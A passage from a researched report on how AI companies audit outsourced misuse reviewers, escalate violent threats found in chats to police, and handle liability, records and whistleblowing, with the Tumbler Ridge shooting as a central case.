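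An auditor needs about 140 violations to estimate the reviewer's recall to within 5 points, which means rereading 2,800 random chats when 5 percent are violations. If weighting the sample by risk score raised that share to 30 percent, fewer than 500 chats would contain 140 violations. The auditor would actually need somewhat more chats than this, because a few chats with a low chance of selection can have a large effect on the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting too heavily by the score made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did.

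The company also has to sample by category, or its audit may miss the rarest harms. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation classifier that OpenAI built before it launched ChatGPT. It reports that 0.04 percent of sampled prompts included self-harm and 0.017 percent included hateful threats. A random audit of 400 prompts would usually contain neither. The paper also rejects accuracy as a measure of annotators' work.

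Instead, for each category, OpenAI's auditors took 10 samples that annotators had labeled as violations and 10 that the classifier scored as more likely than not to be violations. The first 10 showed false alarms, and the other 10 gave an idea of what annotators missed. The auditors combined precision and recall into an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. (The invented reviewer's F1 is 0.63.) Twenty samples are enough to notice that a team has misunderstood a category, but not to rank its members. Neither group would include a violation that both the annotator and the classifier missed.

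OpenAI also used models to search for wrong labels that the audits had missed. It split its training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. Someone then checked a random portion of the cases where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30 percent of the labels checked were wrong, annotators relabeled all the cases where there was disagreement.

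That system checked labels for training a classifier, not decisions about users' accounts, and it is four years old. But OpenAI still wants much the same methods. Its advertisement for an analytics and automation lead lists golden sets, sampling strategies, reviewer calibration, and monitoring of false positives and false negatives.

### Four checks and how people get around them

A *golden set* is a collection of items whose correct labels experts have settled in advance. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company maintains one. Specialists label the items, and software looks for new candidates that differ from those already in the set. When the rules change, the specialists relabel the whole set. Pinterest compares the old and new labels to see the effect of the change, then tests its reviewers and AI models against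 the new labels. In the romance scam, the correct label for four love letters changed from "no violation" to "fraud" when the policy team rewrote the rule. If the golden set had kept the old labels, reviewers who correctly applied the new rule would have been marked wrong.

Companies deliberately include many rare and difficult items in golden sets, so scores on these sets can be misleading. On a set with equal numbers of violations and harmless chats, the invented reviewer's precision would be 95 percent, compared with 49 percent in her queue. The company can use the set to measure her recall and how often she marks harmless chats as violations, then use those rates to estimate her precision in the queue. This works only if the test items are about as hard as those in the queue.

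Reviewers who recognize a test item can take extra time over it or ask a colleague who has seen it before. A vendor that knows when a test will happen can assign its best people to it. The client can make both harder by mixing test items into the ordinary queue and retiring them after a few uses. It can also compare how long reviewers spend on test items and on similar ordinary ones. If they spend nine minutes on the first and three on the second, their test scores don't show how well they label ordinary items.

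In *blind double review*, two people label the same chat without seeing each other's answer, and a third person settles any disagreement. Experts don't have to prepare anything, and reviewers can't spot the test because any chat may be part of it. But reviewers can raise their agreement by choosing the label they expect their colleagues to choose, which is "no violation" in a queue where 95 percent of chats are harmless.

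A target for agreement can make this worse. In *PsyGUARD* (2024), which presents a system for detecting suicide risk in counseling, three annotators labeled data in 27 batches. Any batch that scored below 0.6 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, went back to the annotators until it passed. This may have corrected mistakes, but because every batch had to pass eventually, the final figures can't show how well the annotators agreed on their own. An AI company should record agreement before anyone discusses or revises a label.

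Reviewers also share mistakes, which double review cannot detect. Dobi and colleagues compared the label of a single vendor reviewer with the majority vote of three. In one policy area, the vote reduced the share of missed violations by 2.8 percentage points. An AI model found 8.2 points more of the violations than the single reviewer did, so the reviewer must have missed at least 8.2 percent of them. If three such reviewers made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have reduced the share of missed violations by more than 6 points, unless each reviewer missed over a third of all violations. The improvement was probably smaller because several reviewers missed violations in the same chats.

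*Calibration meetings* are meant to correct such shared mistakes. Reviewers and auditors go through disputed cases and settle how to apply the rule. Markov and colleagues held regular meetings about unclear cases and cases where outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Reviewers may learn to predict the auditor instead of understanding the rule, as Facebook's scoring encouraged its moderators to do. After a meeting, the client should test reviewers on chats that were not discussed, using labels from experts who did not attend.

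*Appeals* add information from the banned user, who knows most about a wrongful ban. Halevy and colleagues list two measures, the share of enforcement decisions that users appeal and the share of appeals that succeed. Both can be low even when many labels are wrong. Suppose the company bans all 925 users the invented reviewer marks. If one in five of the 475 innocent users appeals and all of them win, the company reverses 95 bans, about 10 percent, although 51 percent were wrong. The company can reduce the number of reversals further by hiding the appeal form, and a vendor that handles appeals against its own decisions can reduce it by rejecting them.

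Appeals also reveal almost nothing about missed violations. The 63-year-old woman in the romance scam does not know that a reviewer cleared the letters she received, and the man who sent them has no reason to appeal.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and real disagreement

When a check finds a bad label, the company has to find out what caused it. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They distinguish five causes of wrong or disputed labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. All five can produce the same label, but each needs a different remedy. The examples and remedies in the table apply their list to misuse review.

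| Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A reviewer skips the victim's pasted replies | More time per chat, or a second reader |
| Ambiguity | The rules don't cover love letters that never mention money | A clearer rule with examples |
| Impossibility | The chat contains one letter, which a novelist or a scammer could have written | More context, or a label for "cannot tell" |
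| Subjectivity | Two careful reviewers disagree on whether a joke is harassment | A decision by the policy team, with the disagreement on record |
| Annotator identity | People from the group that a joke is about judge it more harshly | Reviewers from several backgrounds |

A company can separate some causes of disagreement between reviewers by giving a reviewer the same chat again a few weeks later. If she contradicts herself, she was probably careless, or the case is close enough that she could go either way. If she repeats her label while her colleagues disagree, the cause is more likely to be the labeling rule or a difference in judgment. The company can then rewrite the rule and test it on new chats. Any disagreement that remains after a good rewrite probably reflects a difference in judgment.

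Tian and colleagues also compare how often reviewers agree with one another and how often they agree with the golden set. If reviewers often disagree with one another, the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If they agree with one another but not with the golden set, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way. Retraining one reviewer would solve neither problem. Fining the vendor for errors wouldn't either, because fines encourage care but don't clarify an unclear rule.

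The people who use a rule may not say that it is unclear, even when asked. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on visits to companies in Argentina and Bulgaria that label images for clients, and on 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. When asked what quality meant, interviewees gave versions of the same answer, that it means doing what the client expects. A quality analyst, called Nati in the paper, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." A reviewer, Elisabeth, had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

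Staff at both companies usually took their doubts to their superiors instead of discussing them with colleagues. The founder of the Bulgarian company said labeling problems come less from laziness than from misunderstanding the requirements or interpreting them differently. She held "alignment meetings" to make sure everyone saw the images the same way. These meetings make labels more consistent, but if the client's instructions are mistaken, everyone will make the same mistake. Annotators didn't always resent the instructions. When a client let the Argentine team invent its own categories for vehicles, some members worried about not knowing what the client wanted.

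*Whose AI Dream?* (2022) similarly found that full-time annotators at labeling companies rarely questioned the power of managers and clients to shape how they understood the data. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed African data workers about problems at work. Of the 63 who answered that question, 82.5 percent reported fear of reprisal for speaking up and 63.5 percent reported unclear job expectations. A moderators' union distributed the survey, and most respondents had already left their jobs, so the figures don't represent the industry. All three studies concern image labeling, other annotation or social media rather than chatbot misuse.

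An AI company probably shouldn't assume its rules are clear just because a vendor hasn't questioned them. A reviewer who speaks Vietnamese may know that a phrase in a chat is slang for a money mule, someone who moves stolen money for criminals. If the rulebook treats the phrase as harmless and her score depends on matching the client's labels, she will label it harmless. The company would learn more if she could choose the label the rules require and note that she thinks it is wrong, without losing points.

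### When reviewers let AI decide

A reviewer under pressure can also paste the chat into a chatbot and copy its answer. The best evidence that outside workers do this comes from AI training rather than misuse investigation. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media) that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. They rated and improved ChatGPT's answers, work like that of Project Lily. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". There is no count of how many contractors used AI or how many were fired for it.

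Two of the contractors Cox spoke to worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI. Mercor told him that its contracts forbid the use of AI models on projects and that it removes anyone confirmed to have used one. An internal document told the contractors who check other people's work not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to look instead for an overall pattern of signs such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. It also forbade them to explain why they suspected someone, since that would help people hide their use of AI. But without an explanation, an honest worker has a harder time answering a false accusation.

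A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst ones, to sabotage the training. Double review would probably catch both, because random labels produce a kappa near zero and deliberately wrong ones can push it below zero. Reviewers who secretly use AI are harder to catch, because two who ask the same chatbot will agree with each other, which raises their kappa.

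In misuse review, secret AI use would also spoil the company's tests of its own AI reviewers. The company would compare the AI's labels with supposedly human ones, find that they matched, and conclude that it needed fewer people. Worse, a user's private conversation might end up with another company. If the company controls the review platform, it can reduce the risk by blocking copy-and-paste and access to other websites, though a reviewer with a phone can still photograph the screen.

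Companies also give reviewers AI suggestions openly, as Microsoft does when it asks a person to confirm or correct an automated result. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested how well people check such suggestions. Annotators showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Offering extra pay to the best performers made no meaningful difference. People who were less enthusiastic about AI were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes, although over half of the annotators did not answer the questions about their attitudes. A company can reduce this problem by asking reviewers for their own labels before showing them the AI's. It can also insert suggestions it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers accept.

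### How AI, vendor and expert labels compare

Companies have several reasons to let AI do more of the labeling, and recent studies have measured how well it does. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to identify three kinds of content for advertisers to avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death and war; and children's content. The reviewers scored an F1 of 0.98 and cost $974. The best AI models, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.91 and cost $28 and $56.

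Some of the AI's mistakes were crude. Every model classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video titled "grass dealer" about a lawn care company. But the comparison favors the reviewers, because a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their finished work, and someone who sees a label before judging it may be inclined to accept it. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of classification to advertisers, and the models they tested are now old.

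Pinterest's tests are more useful because they include vendors. Dobi and colleagues scored several AI models and trained reviewers at a BPO firm against labels that experts had settled. They published only how each score differed from that of a single vendor reviewer. The table gives these differences in percentage points, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless items that the labeler marked as violations.

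| Labeler | Area A: recall | Area A: false alarms | Area A: F1 | Area B: recall | Area B: false alarms | Area B: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of three vendor reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
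| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

By F1, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than one vendor reviewer in both areas, and a vote among three AI labels did slightly worse. Three vendor reviewers together did better than every AI option. But the labeler with the higher F1 on a golden set can be the wrong choice for a real queue. If the Area B differences carried over to the invented queue, Gemini would find 41 more violations than the vendor's reviewer and mark about 350 more harmless chats as violations. That may be acceptable if a person rereads whatever it marks, but not if every mark leads to a ban. Pinterest uses these AI labels only for statistics, not to take action against anyone.

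AI reviewers have an advantage in such tests over vendor reviewers, who don't get to practice on the test items. Tian and colleagues explain that Pinterest's engineers change a model's instructions, test it on the golden set and then adjust the instructions again. After many rounds, the instructions may suit the test items better than they suit new content. A company can correct for this by withholding part of the golden set from its engineers until the final test.

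AI labels have improved fast. When Tian and colleagues tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on adult content, its false alarm rate was over 40 points higher than a single human reviewer's. In the other Pinterest study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was less than 4 points higher. Some of that difference comes from the studies' different golden sets, but tests of models from early 2026 probably still understate what AI reviewers can do now.

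Cost strengthens the case for AI. Tian and colleagues report that Pinterest cut the cost of labeling for its statistics more than 30-fold by replacing the majority vote of three people with AI labels. The company still tests the model on an unchanged golden set to detect technical faults, and on newly added items to see whether it is becoming less accurate as content changes. An AI company would need both checks, since scammers who switch from love letters to fake job offers can evade a model that works exactly as before.

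None of these studies isolates the effect of outsourcing. At Pinterest, the vendor's reviewers differ from the experts in training and expertise as well as employer, and probably also in pay and time per item. The experts' labels also define what is correct, so the comparison cannot detect the experts' own errors. Markov and colleagues likewise treated OpenAI's own auditors as right whenever they disagreed with outside annotators. Levi and colleagues don't separate employees from vendor staff. A gap between a vendor's labels and the experts' could come entirely from differences, such as training, that the client could remove while keeping the vendor.

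An AI company could run the missing experiment itself. It would give a group of employees and a group of vendor reviewers the same pay, training, rules, tools, time per chat and access to experts, then randomly assign chats from one queue to the two groups. People outside both groups would decide the correct labels without knowing who had reviewed each chat. Hiding about 700 known violations among each group's chats would give the company a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap in recall. If the gap disappeared under equal conditions, the company could improve its labels by changing the vendor's conditions, without hiring anyone.

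## Escalating dangerous cases and answering for the decision

An audit may not find a wrong label until weeks after a reviewer records it. That is soon enough to restore a novelist's account but too late to prevent a shooting. When a conversation may involve a threat to someone's life, the reviewer has to escalate it at once. If she works for a vendor, the case then has to pass from the vendor to the AI company.

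### From the vendor's reviewer to the police

In a hypothetical case, a vendor's reviewer on the night shift reads a chat in which a man gives his former wife's address, mentions when she leaves for work and asks how long the police usually take to reach her street. The reviewer can tell from the written rules that the chat is a violation, but not whether the man intends harm. She can't see his other chats and doesn't know which police force covers the address.

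The table shows one way to organize what happens next. The time limits are suggestions, because OpenAI's descriptions of its process don't include any.

| Who has the case | What this person may decide | Time limit | What goes on record |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Vendor's reviewer | To escalate, without asking anyone's permission | 5 minutes | The worrying passages, her reasons and the time |
| Vendor's lead | To add context, such as the meaning of slang, but not to stop the escalation | 10 minutes | Any disagreement with the reviewer |
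| AI company's analyst | To close the account, look for others, dismiss the case or recommend calling the police | 30 minutes | What the analyst looked at, a risk rating and the reasons for it |
| AI company's legal staff | Whether to call the police, which force to call and what data to hand over | 30 minutes | The decision, who made it and any recommendation it overruled |
| Police | What to do about the man | Outside the company's control | The officer's name, a case number and, later, the outcome |

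If everyone keeps to these limits, the police hear about the man within 75 minutes. If the legal staff don't answer in time, the analyst should be able to call the police herself, because otherwise a lawyer who misses the phone call has in effect decided against telling them.

The lead cannot veto an escalation because a vendor's managers might stop a case that the AI company would want to see. They may not want to bother the client, as reportedly happened at Cognizant's Phoenix site.

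Even without a veto, people can lose or misjudge a case at each handover. Suppose that 90 percent of serious cases get through each of three handovers: from reviewer to lead, from lead to analyst, and from analyst to legal staff. The share that reaches the legal staff is

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729*

The people who can call the police never see 27 percent of the serious cases, although each handover on its own looks fairly reliable. If the queue has 20 serious threats a month, between 14 and 15 reach them.

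With a direct line for threats to life, the reviewer's alert goes straight to an on-duty analyst at the AI company who has the authority to call the police. The lead and the legal staff get copies. Because there is only one handover, alerts about 18 of the 20 threats reach the analyst, and they do so sooner.

The analyst also receives all the false alarms. If the queue has 10,000 flagged chats a month and reviewers escalate 5 percent of the harmless ones, she and her colleagues have to read about 517 chats. A lead with a veto who stopped four in five false alarms would cut this to about 116, but would also stop about two real threats. At ten minutes a chat and $60 an hour, the direct line costs the company about $4,000 a month more in analysts' time, or roughly $1,200 for each additional serious case that reaches someone who can act.

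The 73 percent figure assumes that every handover loses the same share of threats. The first reader probably misses the vaguest ones, so later readers may find the rest easier to recognize and miss fewer of them. But if each person passes on a summary instead of the chat, the next one has less information and may miss more. The company can measure the losses by planting realistic invented threats in the queue and recording how many reach the analyst and how quickly. Someone on duty has to know which ones are tests, so that nobody calls the police about them.

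The threshold for waking an analyst should be much lower than the threshold for calling the police. Ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $10, so if one alert in a thousand is real, the company spends $10,000 to find it, which is not much for a chance to save a life. A mistaken call to the police can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel. A false alarm should not lower a reviewer's accuracy score if she had a sensible reason for raising it.

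### How OpenAI handles threats to others

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that when users plan to harm others, the company sends their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, it did not refer users who might harm themselves to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

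OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a longer description, with two stages of human review. "Trained personnel" first read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior. They can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. Staff then investigate a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more thoroughly, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

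"Trained personnel" could be employees or a vendor's staff, and OpenAI doesn't say who makes the final decision to call the police. Its job advertisements suggest that employees handle the later stages. One advertisement, for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* with at least five years' experience, is for an in-house team that handles the highest-priority escalations around the clock. The analysts work rotating shifts and manage incidents that require difficult interpretations of policy or law.

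OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* in Dublin builds escalation processes and works with "Vendor teams" on new processes and tools. Some escalations most likely start with a vendor and end with an employee, though neither advertisement describes the path a case takes.

OpenAI refers few enough cases to police for employees to decide every one. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade site PPC Land. The company did not break the referrals down by country or type of threat, or say how many cases its staff had to read to find them. It has promised a report on violence and other community safety issues every six months, starting in early 2027.

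Reports of child sexual abuse are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for them. At that volume a company may well need a vendor's help. It can also write fairly clear rules for which images to report, but not for predicting whether a user will carry out a threat.

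### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then went to her former school and killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a police referral.

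O'Leary did not say who conducted the human review. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI employees had flagged the account over descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen staff members debated whether to alert the authorities. Employees therefore took part in the decision, though a vendor's reviewer may have read the chats before them.

Lawyers for the victims give a different account of OpenAI's decision, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), an NPR report. They allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

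Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive in charge of the investigations team and the legal department, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. The plaintiffs make the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that they believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police, in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026), but his apology did not settle who had made the decision.

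After OpenAI banned the attacker, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's existing system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found the account only after her name became public. Closing an account without telling anyone can therefore leave the company knowing less about a dangerous user than it did before.

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it now. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company considers the risk imminent. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses. The direct contacts would also help a vendor's reviewer, who might be on another continent and not know how Canada organizes its police.

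According to the letter, OpenAI had started working with outside experts on its criteria "several months" earlier, so probably before the shooting. If it had then reread the cases it had closed under the old criteria, it might have referred this one in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked for a similar check of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, to reassess whether the RCMP should see it. A company can do such a check only if it still has the conversations, or good notes on them.

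Canadian officials have otherwise relied on pressure and lawsuits. After a meeting in February, Solomon complained that OpenAI had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued in September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

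There is no evidence that outsourcing contributed to OpenAI's failure to call the police. The case reached people who could have made the call, so a direct line to them would not have changed anything. If OpenAI's account is correct, its threshold was too high. If the plaintiffs are correct, the investigators judged the danger well but lacked the authority to act. Either problem could happen at a company that employs all its reviewers.

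A vendor would probably make the second problem worse. Employees who disagree with a decision can argue with the people making it, as about a dozen apparently did at OpenAI. A vendor's reviewer may never hear what happened after she escalated a chat, and her employer has a contract to protect. Whether it uses employees or a vendor, the company could tell everyone who recommended calling the police what it decided and why, and let any of them ask for a second decision within the hour. Someone with no responsibility for the company's image should make that second decision.

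A lower threshold also has drawbacks. According to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. That argument is reasonable, although Edelson PC, which represents the victims, has an interest in making it look weak.

Rijo describes a recent case in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his questions but not ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's post on its referrals links to a news report of the arrest to support its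 claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, but if the man is innocent, the case shows the harm a referral can do.

### Who is responsible in law

When a vendor's reviewer misses a threat, the victim's family is likely to sue the AI company. British Columbia's suit names only Altman and four OpenAI entities as defendants. So do two other suits in California, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which name only Altman and OpenAI entities. Vendors may still be open to such suits. The plaintiffs may have named no vendor because they didn't know whether one was involved, or because they preferred to sue the company with more money.

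*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) goes through the province's eight claims. The first, failure to warn the police, builds on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist can have a duty to protect a person a patient threatens. No court has yet extended that duty to an AI company. OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases to go to Canadian courts and has not yet answered the substance of the claims.

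The claim of *negligent undertaking* matters most for outsourcing. The province argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and reporting threats, then did it carelessly. To win, the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do this. A company that makes such a promise in its own name would have trouble blaming a vendor's reviewer for breaking it. It could separately ask the vendor to cover some of its losses under their contract.

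Whether a company legally knows what its vendor's staff know is a harder question. The province also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, a claim that Sharma notes depends on actual knowledge and intent. If a vendor's reviewer had been the only person to read the attacker's chats, OpenAI could argue that it knew nothing about them. A court might reject this argument by treating the vendor as OpenAI's agent, since the law often assumes that a principal knows what its agent learns on the job. The Tumbler Ridge suits are unlikely to settle this question because the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own staff knew about the chats.

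The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026), in an *AI & Law* column for the news site iNews24, points out that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may face heavier liability than one that never looks, because courts may see it as in control of the risk. A company could respond by looking less, or by having a vendor read the chats and asking it for as few details as possible. Jeong argues that companies can't give up detection, so they need a sound way of deciding what to do once they find a threat. He adds that a chat that falls short of OpenAI's threshold for calling the police may still meet the legal one.

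Data protection law is clearer about who is responsible. Under EU law, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller*, and a vendor that handles the data on its instructions is a *processor*. The controller must choose a processor it can rely on and remains responsible for the processing. The processor can also be liable, for instance if it ignores the controller's instructions.

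In September 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that a data controller has to tell people who will receive their data before passing it on, even if the recipient can't identify them (Constantin, 2026). *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* applies this duty to Project Lily, whose contractors don't see usernames. The same reasoning should cover a vendor that reads flagged chats with the names removed. But the duty concerns what users know about the use of their data, and doesn't determine who is to blame if nobody calls the police.

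US bank regulators applied a similar principle in their 2023 guidance, under which a bank is as responsible for work it outsources as for work it does itself. The guidance doesn't cover AI companies, but it would be a simple model for a rule that did.

### Records for reconstructing a decision

A court can hold a company responsible without learning exactly what went wrong. More than a year after OpenAI decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, the company and the plaintiffs still disagree about who made the decision. British Columbia doesn't have the chat logs and plans to amend its complaint once OpenAI produces them.

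Using a vendor can make the facts harder to establish. OpenAI asked for the cases to move to Canada, arguing that many of the witnesses and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A vendor's reviewer in the Philippines could be just as hard to reach, and may have left the vendor by the time anyone asks.

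Jeong recommends that companies settle in advance who decides and by what criteria, and that they keep the reasons and the chain of approval in a form that nobody can change later. For a case that starts with a vendor, the file should contain:

- the whole conversation, including the model's replies, and which parts of it each person saw
- the source of the flag, its score and the version of the software that raised it
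- the rules and referral criteria in force that day
- the name and employer of each person who handled the case, when they opened and closed it, and what they recommended and why
- any recommendation that someone overruled, with that person's name and reasons
- what the company told the police, whom it told and when
- later developments, such as a second account, an appeal or the result of a police investigation

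If the company kept the whole conversation on file, it could answer an objection like the Brazilian lawyer's. Keeping the old criteria matters because a decision that looks careless now may have followed the rules of the time, in which case whoever wrote those rules is at fault. The software should record the times, since people can mark work as done when it isn't, as USIS staff allegedly did with background checks.

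A company has more reason to leave out the entry on overruled recommendations than any other, because it could be damaging in court. That entry would also do much to resolve the dispute over Tumbler Ridge. Staff should therefore record their recommendations before they learn the decision, in a system that keeps every earlier version.

A file like this contains much private material, often about people who meant no harm. The company can limit the full version to escalated cases, restrict who may open it and set a deletion date that leaves enough time for appeals and lawsuits. The vendor doesn't need a copy. But OpenAI's moderation platform doesn't keep samples after the review, so OpenAI has to save what a vendor's reviewer saw to its own file before she closes the case.

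## What workers can report and outsiders can check

A case file does little good if nobody with authority reads it. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at a vendor in Manila notices that the romance scammers have returned, now posing as a surgeon instead of an engineer. She escalates six of their letters in a month. Her team lead sends each one back because it doesn't ask for money yet, and reminds her about her handling time. She believes that people are losing their savings and that neither the vendor nor the AI company wants to know. She can complain to either company, a regulator or a journalist.

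### Complaining to the vendor or the AI company

A contract worker with a complaint can most easily take it to her employer, but the managers who handle it would have to meet the contract's targets and may not want to trouble the client.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives a vendor's staff a second way to report concerns. It covers the "extended workforce" (people who work for OpenAI through other firms) and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief, so a reviewer doesn't have to prove that the concern is true.

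Where she should take her concern depends on how she describes it. If she accuses her lead of deliberately breaking OpenAI's rules, she is reporting misconduct. In a footnote to the misconduct part of the policy, OpenAI asks its extended workforce to go to their "primary employer first", unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A complaint about the vendor's managers would therefore go first to the vendor, which would decide whether to tell OpenAI.

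If she reports instead that OpenAI's safeguards miss this kind of scam, she is raising an AI safety concern. OpenAI's examples of such concerns include insufficient protection against known misuse, and the footnote is not attached to them. She can report the concern at any time to OpenAI's Compliance team or its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. The same six letters could support either complaint, so a careful adviser would probably tell her to describe them as a safety concern.

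A worker who raises a safety concern with OpenAI instead of reporting misconduct gives up a formal investigation and a timetable for hearing back. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally sends an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may take the concern to senior leadership or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

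Complaining to the employer first makes sense when a vendor's supervisor bullies someone, because the vendor has to deal with its own staff. It makes much less sense for complaints about the work OpenAI is paying for, and OpenAI could add those to the footnote's exceptions in a few words.

A promise not to retaliate also protects a worker less when it comes from a client than when it comes from an employer. OpenAI can discipline its own staff or stop using a vendor, but the vendor decides whether to renew the reviewer's contract. Thirty to 45 days after some investigations, OpenAI may ask the person who complained whether anyone has retaliated. If her contract has three more months left, that is too early to know whether the vendor will renew it. An AI company could require its vendors to explain in writing why they let go of anyone who had raised a concern in the past year.

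Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's earlier policy because its channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, which may be an improvement, depending on how independent Compliance is of the legal team.

Anthropic's equivalents are narrower. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for employees, including an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, which is close to what the reviewer needs. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies that November, Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy.

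Anthropic has published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, although research partners and organizations that evaluate its models can apparently use it too. Ignoring a romance scam would not normally breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a vendor's reviewer who sees this happen has no clear, publicly documented way to report it to Anthropic.

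Google expects vendors' staff to follow its general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against workers who report violations. The code is about conduct at work, so it doesn't settle where a vendor's reviewer should take a disagreement over how Google handles misuse.

### Going to a regulator

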